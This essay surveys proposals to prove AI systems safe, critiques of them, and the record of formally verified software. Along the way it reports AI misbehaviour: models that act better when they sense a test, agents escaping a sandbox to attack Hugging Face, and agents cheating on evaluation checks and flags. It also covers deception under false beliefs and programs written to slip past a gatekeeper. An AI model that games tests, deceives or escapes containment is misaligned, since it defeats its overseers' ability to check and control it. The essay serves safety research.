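Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit, showing that such systems are easy to make. This behaviour may also arise without developers deliberately training for it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

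A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving any better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. Each model attempted a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, but that of the previous version only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the figures hold up, a developer who included that line in a test would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating rate on this task by a factor of almost five.

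## Proposals to prove AI systems safe, and the record of verified software

A system that passes every test may still behave differently in real use, so some researchers want developers to prove that an AI system is safe before they deploy it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general design with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
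- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does. A weaker guarantee is an estimate of that limit, which becomes correct as computing time grows. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should be conservative where it can't be exact.

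Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't justify enough confidence in an AI system's safety. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also say that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a failure, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even this is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is lower than that needs about three million miles without a failure, and the result holds only while conditions stay the same.

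### A valid proof and an accident

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and detects people 3 metres away. The specification is that it never drives into a person standing in its path. The world model assumes that the brakes reduce its speed by at least 1 metre per second every second. The stopping distance is

speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres,

so the verifier correctly concludes that the robot always stops in time. Then somebody spills water on the floor, the braking rate falls to 0.5, and the robot needs 4 metres. It hits the person, although the proof contains no mistake.

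The specification can also be at fault. On a dry floor the robot stops after 2 metres, but the boxes it is carrying slide off and injure the person. The specification covered only the robot. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem in either case. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a similar example of a pizza delivery drone that sets the pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the customer's address.

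Engineers can protect against the wet floor by making the model more cautious. Suppose they assume only that the braking rate is at least 0.4. At 2 metres per second the robot might then need 5 metres to stop, so the proof fails. At 1.5 metres per second it needs at most 2.8 metres, and the proof succeeds. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. The robot has to move a quarter slower, but engineers don't need to measure exactly how slippery the floor is. They still have to establish, by means other than the proof, that the braking rate never falls below 0.4. If an oil spill reduced it to 0.2, the robot would need 5.6 metres to stop even at the lower speed.

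### The critics and a reply

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds think advocates of guaranteed safe AI promise too much. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original paper, answered them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

Dickson mainly objects that any guarantee will apply to a simplified model and not to the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers verified that the onboard software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have stopped the computer. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

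Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact, as in the cautious version of the robot. Dickson also argues that a proof would need detailed and complete data about the starting state of the world. This is too strong, because proving a limit on the robot's stopping distance requires a limit on slipperiness, not a map of every puddle. For cases where the model is wrong, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a safer mode if they differ. The robot could measure its grip whenever it brakes and slow to a crawl if the grip is too low. This would prevent many accidents, but not one where the first slippery patch the robot meets is in front of a person.

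A commenter on the reply objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring is still needed, because the proof shows only what follows from its assumptions, and the monitor checks whether they hold. But the objection is a reasonable criticism of the word "guarantee", which suggests that nobody needs to check the assumptions.

The critics and Ammann also disagree about these points:

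- **Certainty.** Dickson takes advocates to be promising failure rates of zero. Ammann answers that a proven limit of 1 per cent is also a guarantee, and the original definition supports this.
- **Duration.** Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann replies that this can be enough if a simple backup can take over. A learned program could steer the robot however it liked, as long as the verifier confirmed before each move that the brakes could still stop it in time.
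- **Size.** Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but wants to verify the actions that the model proposes, not the model. Robustness certificates do cover some very large networks, but only for a narrow property.
- **Identity.** Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks and hardware that resists tampering.

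The argument about DNA synthesis shows that the choice of specification affects both how hard a proof is and what it guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for proposing that synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro responded under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had meant something much easier. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. This looks feasible, but the proof wouldn't establish whether the permitted sequences are harmless. Ammann suggests checking whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell. Ammann acknowledges that this would block some useful gene therapies. Because the check concerns infection, it also wouldn't cover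 DNA that codes for a toxin.

Ammann says engineers don't have to define safety as a whole. For each application, they can list the states a system must not enter, in a form that other people can inspect. This suits power grids and supply chains. But Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

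The same commenter complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about powerful general AI when asked why it is important. Another asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann's partial answer is to accept a solution only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Another commenter pointed out that the AI might still send information through the time it takes to answer. A more basic limitation is that few useful questions have exactly one correct answer.

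Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can avoid the problem by building only AI tools that solve formal problems. A user can turn such a tool into an agent by writing a short loop that repeatedly queries it for the next action and carries that action out. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't see it as a substitute for making general systems safe.

### The UK programme in 2026

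The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). At the programme's launch, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits while they did jobs such as balancing an electricity grid. The programme also aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

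In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI systems for this work. David Dalrymple, who then led the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann reports in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

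The main application of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is now cybersecurity. According to the programme's page, the agency dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, though existing ones will finish. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. One reason for the change was that the original plan wrongly assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available.

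In 2025 the commenter who objected to monitoring called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that the paper was less than a year old. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA still describes its main demonstrations as future work, so the request remains unmet. Because the programme changed direction, its success would mostly be evidence about secure software, and much weaker evidence about whether a gatekeeper could control a powerful general AI.

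Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs well before it helped much with models and specifications. The revised thesis partly supports this prediction. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proving, trust comes to depend on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit. The programme is therefore also funding work on using AI to help people find hidden assumptions and surprising consequences in a specification before they rely on it.

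### Systems that keep learning

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, object that a proof about a fixed system ignores how the system changes as it learns. They study agents whose beliefs about the world are wrong in ways that experience can't correct. In one experiment, language models chose between an honest action worth 10 points and a deceptive one worth 100 points if it succeeded and −100 if it was caught. Honesty scores higher on average when the chance of being caught is above 45 per cent. The researchers used prompts to make some models believe the chance was always very low, for example below 10 per cent. Those models kept deceiving almost every time, even when the real chance was close to 100 per cent.

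Xu and colleagues conclude that a policy could pass the verifier within the agent's own mistaken view of the world and still be catastrophic. This seems to misread the proposal. In Dalrymple and colleagues' design, the verifier has its own world model, which people can inspect. Even if an agent is certain that nobody will catch it, the verifier doesn't use that belief. It checks whether an action meets the specification, not whether the action is best for the agent. The verifier's model can also be wrong, but that is the wet-floor problem, which the original paper discusses.

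The objection about learning is stronger, because approving the robot's steering program once doesn't cover what the program becomes if it keeps learning. Checking every move before the robot makes it would solve this, since the stopping distance doesn't depend on why the robot chose the move. But it wouldn't help if people changed their behaviour. Warehouse staff who notice that the robot always stops might start stepping out a metre in front of it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may similarly become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. Their definition requires the world model to include such effects, but nobody can write down in advance every way people might adapt.

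Xu and colleagues propose to call a system safe if none of the behaviours it could settle into is unsafe. A robot that hit one person, learned from the accident and never hit anyone again could satisfy this definition, whereas a proof that it never hits anyone would rule out the accident. The definition is therefore not a strictly stronger condition, although Xu and colleagues describe it as one. It also needs a list of unsafe actions, so it doesn't avoid the problem of specification.

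### Programs that a gatekeeper can't approve

Even with a perfect specification, a gatekeeper can't recognize every safe program. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it runs. A program must never open a certain safe. The gatekeeper uses a rulebook to approve programs, and every approval must come with evidence that a computer can check.

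Any such rulebook that never approves an unsafe program will also fail to approve some safe one. An example is a program that searches through every possible piece of evidence for one that would make the rulebook approve that same program, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook approved the program on any evidence, the search would find that evidence and the safe would open, so the approval would be wrong. A rulebook that makes no mistakes therefore never approves the program, which searches forever and leaves the safe shut, so it is safe. Adding a rule to approve this program doesn't help, because a similar program can be written for the longer rulebook.

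For some other rules, a gatekeeper can't even confirm every violation. For example, if the rule is that a program must eventually answer every request, no amount of waiting can show that an answer will never come. A time limit makes all these questions answerable in principle, but Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program until the limit.

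The argument is sound, but less discouraging than the paper's title suggests. A gatekeeper can refuse any program that doesn't come with a proof, even if some of those programs are safe, as Linux does with eBPF, a facility for adding small programs to its core. Pérez-Acle makes this point too, and he also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent opened the safe. Apart from programs whose behaviour he couldn't settle, running each one for 128 steps was enough to catch every violation. The hard cases are programs designed to be hard to check, which is still a concern if an AI writes them to get past the gatekeeper.

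### What a safety proof takes for granted

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, ask what else must be true before a proof of safety justifies trust in a deployed system. They list four conditions:

- The program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs.
- The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent, meaning that it can't prove a contradiction.
- The specification captures what people mean by safety.
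- The model matches the deployed system.

Their main example is a security breach in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out through a package registry, the service that supplied them with software, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but had tested the registry only as a way to fetch software. The agents found that they could also make it send requests to other computers.

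Nobody had tried to prove that sandbox safe. Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same model of the registry would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. They are right, and this is the same failure as in the wet floor example. Writing the proof might have led an engineer to ask what else the registry could do, but the mathematics would not have required anyone to ask.

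The proof checker can fail as well. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. In 2026 its developers fixed several errors that AI systems had helped find in its kernel, the small core program that does the checking. An OpenAI agent found two ways to use one of these errors to prove a false statement. Kang and Kim recommend rechecking important proofs with an independent program.

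Different systems can use the same proof checker and the same mathematical theory. But a specification that forbids a robot to hit people is of no use for a sandbox, so people have to examine each new specification. The claim that systems can share everything except the match between the model and reality is therefore too strong.

### Verified software in use

Software engineers have had decades of experience with these conditions. WPA2, for many years the standard protection for Wi-Fi, begins with a "four-way handshake" in which a device and a router agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that each side confirms the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protection anyway, without contradicting either result. Their attack works like this:

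1. The router sends the third message of the handshake. The device installs the key and starts to encrypt its data, giving each packet a number.
2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, so the router sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and starts the numbering from the beginning.

The key and the packet number together determine a string of random-looking bits, which the device combines with the data to encrypt it. After the reset, the device reuses the same string for different data. Suppose the string is 1101 and the two pieces of data are 0110 and 0011. Encryption flips each data bit where the string has a 1, which gives 1011 and 1110. These results differ in the second and fourth places, as do the original pieces of data. An attacker who compares the results and can guess one piece of data, such as a standard greeting, can therefore work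 out the other.

The proofs were correct, because the attacker never learns the key, but they didn't cover when a device should install it. Manufacturers fixed the problem by making devices refuse to reinstall a key already in use. In 2020, three years after the attack had shown that the specification needed to cover key installation, Cas Cremers and colleagues published a more detailed analysis that included it and proved the repaired version secure.

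Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such gaps systematically in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code connecting the verified part to things such as the network and disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results. The researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves, though protocol mistakes are common in unverified systems of this kind.

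The strongest evidence for verification comes from compilers, which translate programmers' code into processor instructions. CompCert, a C compiler, has a core that comes with a proof that translation preserves the program's meaning. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it alongside other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random programs, translated each with several compilers, and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested sometimes translated valid programs wrongly without any warning. In CompCert, they found such errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover. After its developers fixed those, the researchers found no more wrong translations in about six years of processor time.

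Ammann also cites the success of HACMS, a US military research programme. Its engineers put verified components, including an operating system core called seL4, into real vehicles, one of them a helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by a team of professional hackers.

This record supports parts of both arguments. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right that failures move to the assumptions and the specification, which is where the Wi-Fi attack and most of Fonseca and colleagues' bugs were. But the verified parts held up very well, and engineers who know they can trust the core can concentrate on the rest. These projects also had a definition of correct behaviour, which most AI systems lack. A compiler is correct if the translated program does what the original does, and C has a written standard that defines most of what a program should do, but no such standard exists for the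 behaviour of an AI assistant.

### When AI writes the code and the proof

A weak specification becomes more dangerous when an AI searches for something that satisfies it. Suppose the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification. A human programmer would hardly ever write that program, but an automatic search could return it because it satisfies the specification.

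Levine imagines a tool that finds a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. This happened in November 2025 with a problem posed by Paul Erdős. He had stated it in three papers, but two of them omitted an important condition, which made the problem much easier. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, correctly proved the easier version in Lean within hours, but this didn't settle the harder one. Terence Tao pointed out that the easier version follows from a known result.

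Tests have the same weakness. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced that its system had written code for graphics processors that ran 10 to 100 times faster than usual. It later admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation program that let some of the code skip the check for correct results. In the July 2026 incident, each of OpenAI's agents was supposed to break into a target and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data used as evidence of success. According to OpenAI's report, which Kang and Kim summarize, most agents had already obtained their flag by cheating.

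Mathematicians can often avoid this problem because they agree on what they want to prove. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that a certain function, written ζ, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is ½. Kang and Kim report that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced, many of them with proofs in Lean. One result is that ζ never equals zero at a point whose real part is above 7/8, which is a weaker version of the hypothesis.

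Lean checks the steps of such a proof, which leaves a reader to check the short formal statement and the definitions it uses, such as the definition of ζ in Lean's mathematical library. OpenAI's catalogue of the Lean files still listed the statement as unchecked in October, but number theorists agree on what such a statement should say. As Kang and Kim point out, a proof about ζ also doesn't need to match a deployed system, because ζ is a mathematical function.

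Nobody has a comparable statement of safety for a general AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as an example, that an AI should never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. Making this precise requires defining harm and causation, and they acknowledge that neither is easy to formalize in general. A doctor's AI assistant might recommend an operation that hurts the patient for a month and adds ten years to their life. Whether that counts as harm depends on what the patient would want, which can't be determined by using a more powerful theorem prover.
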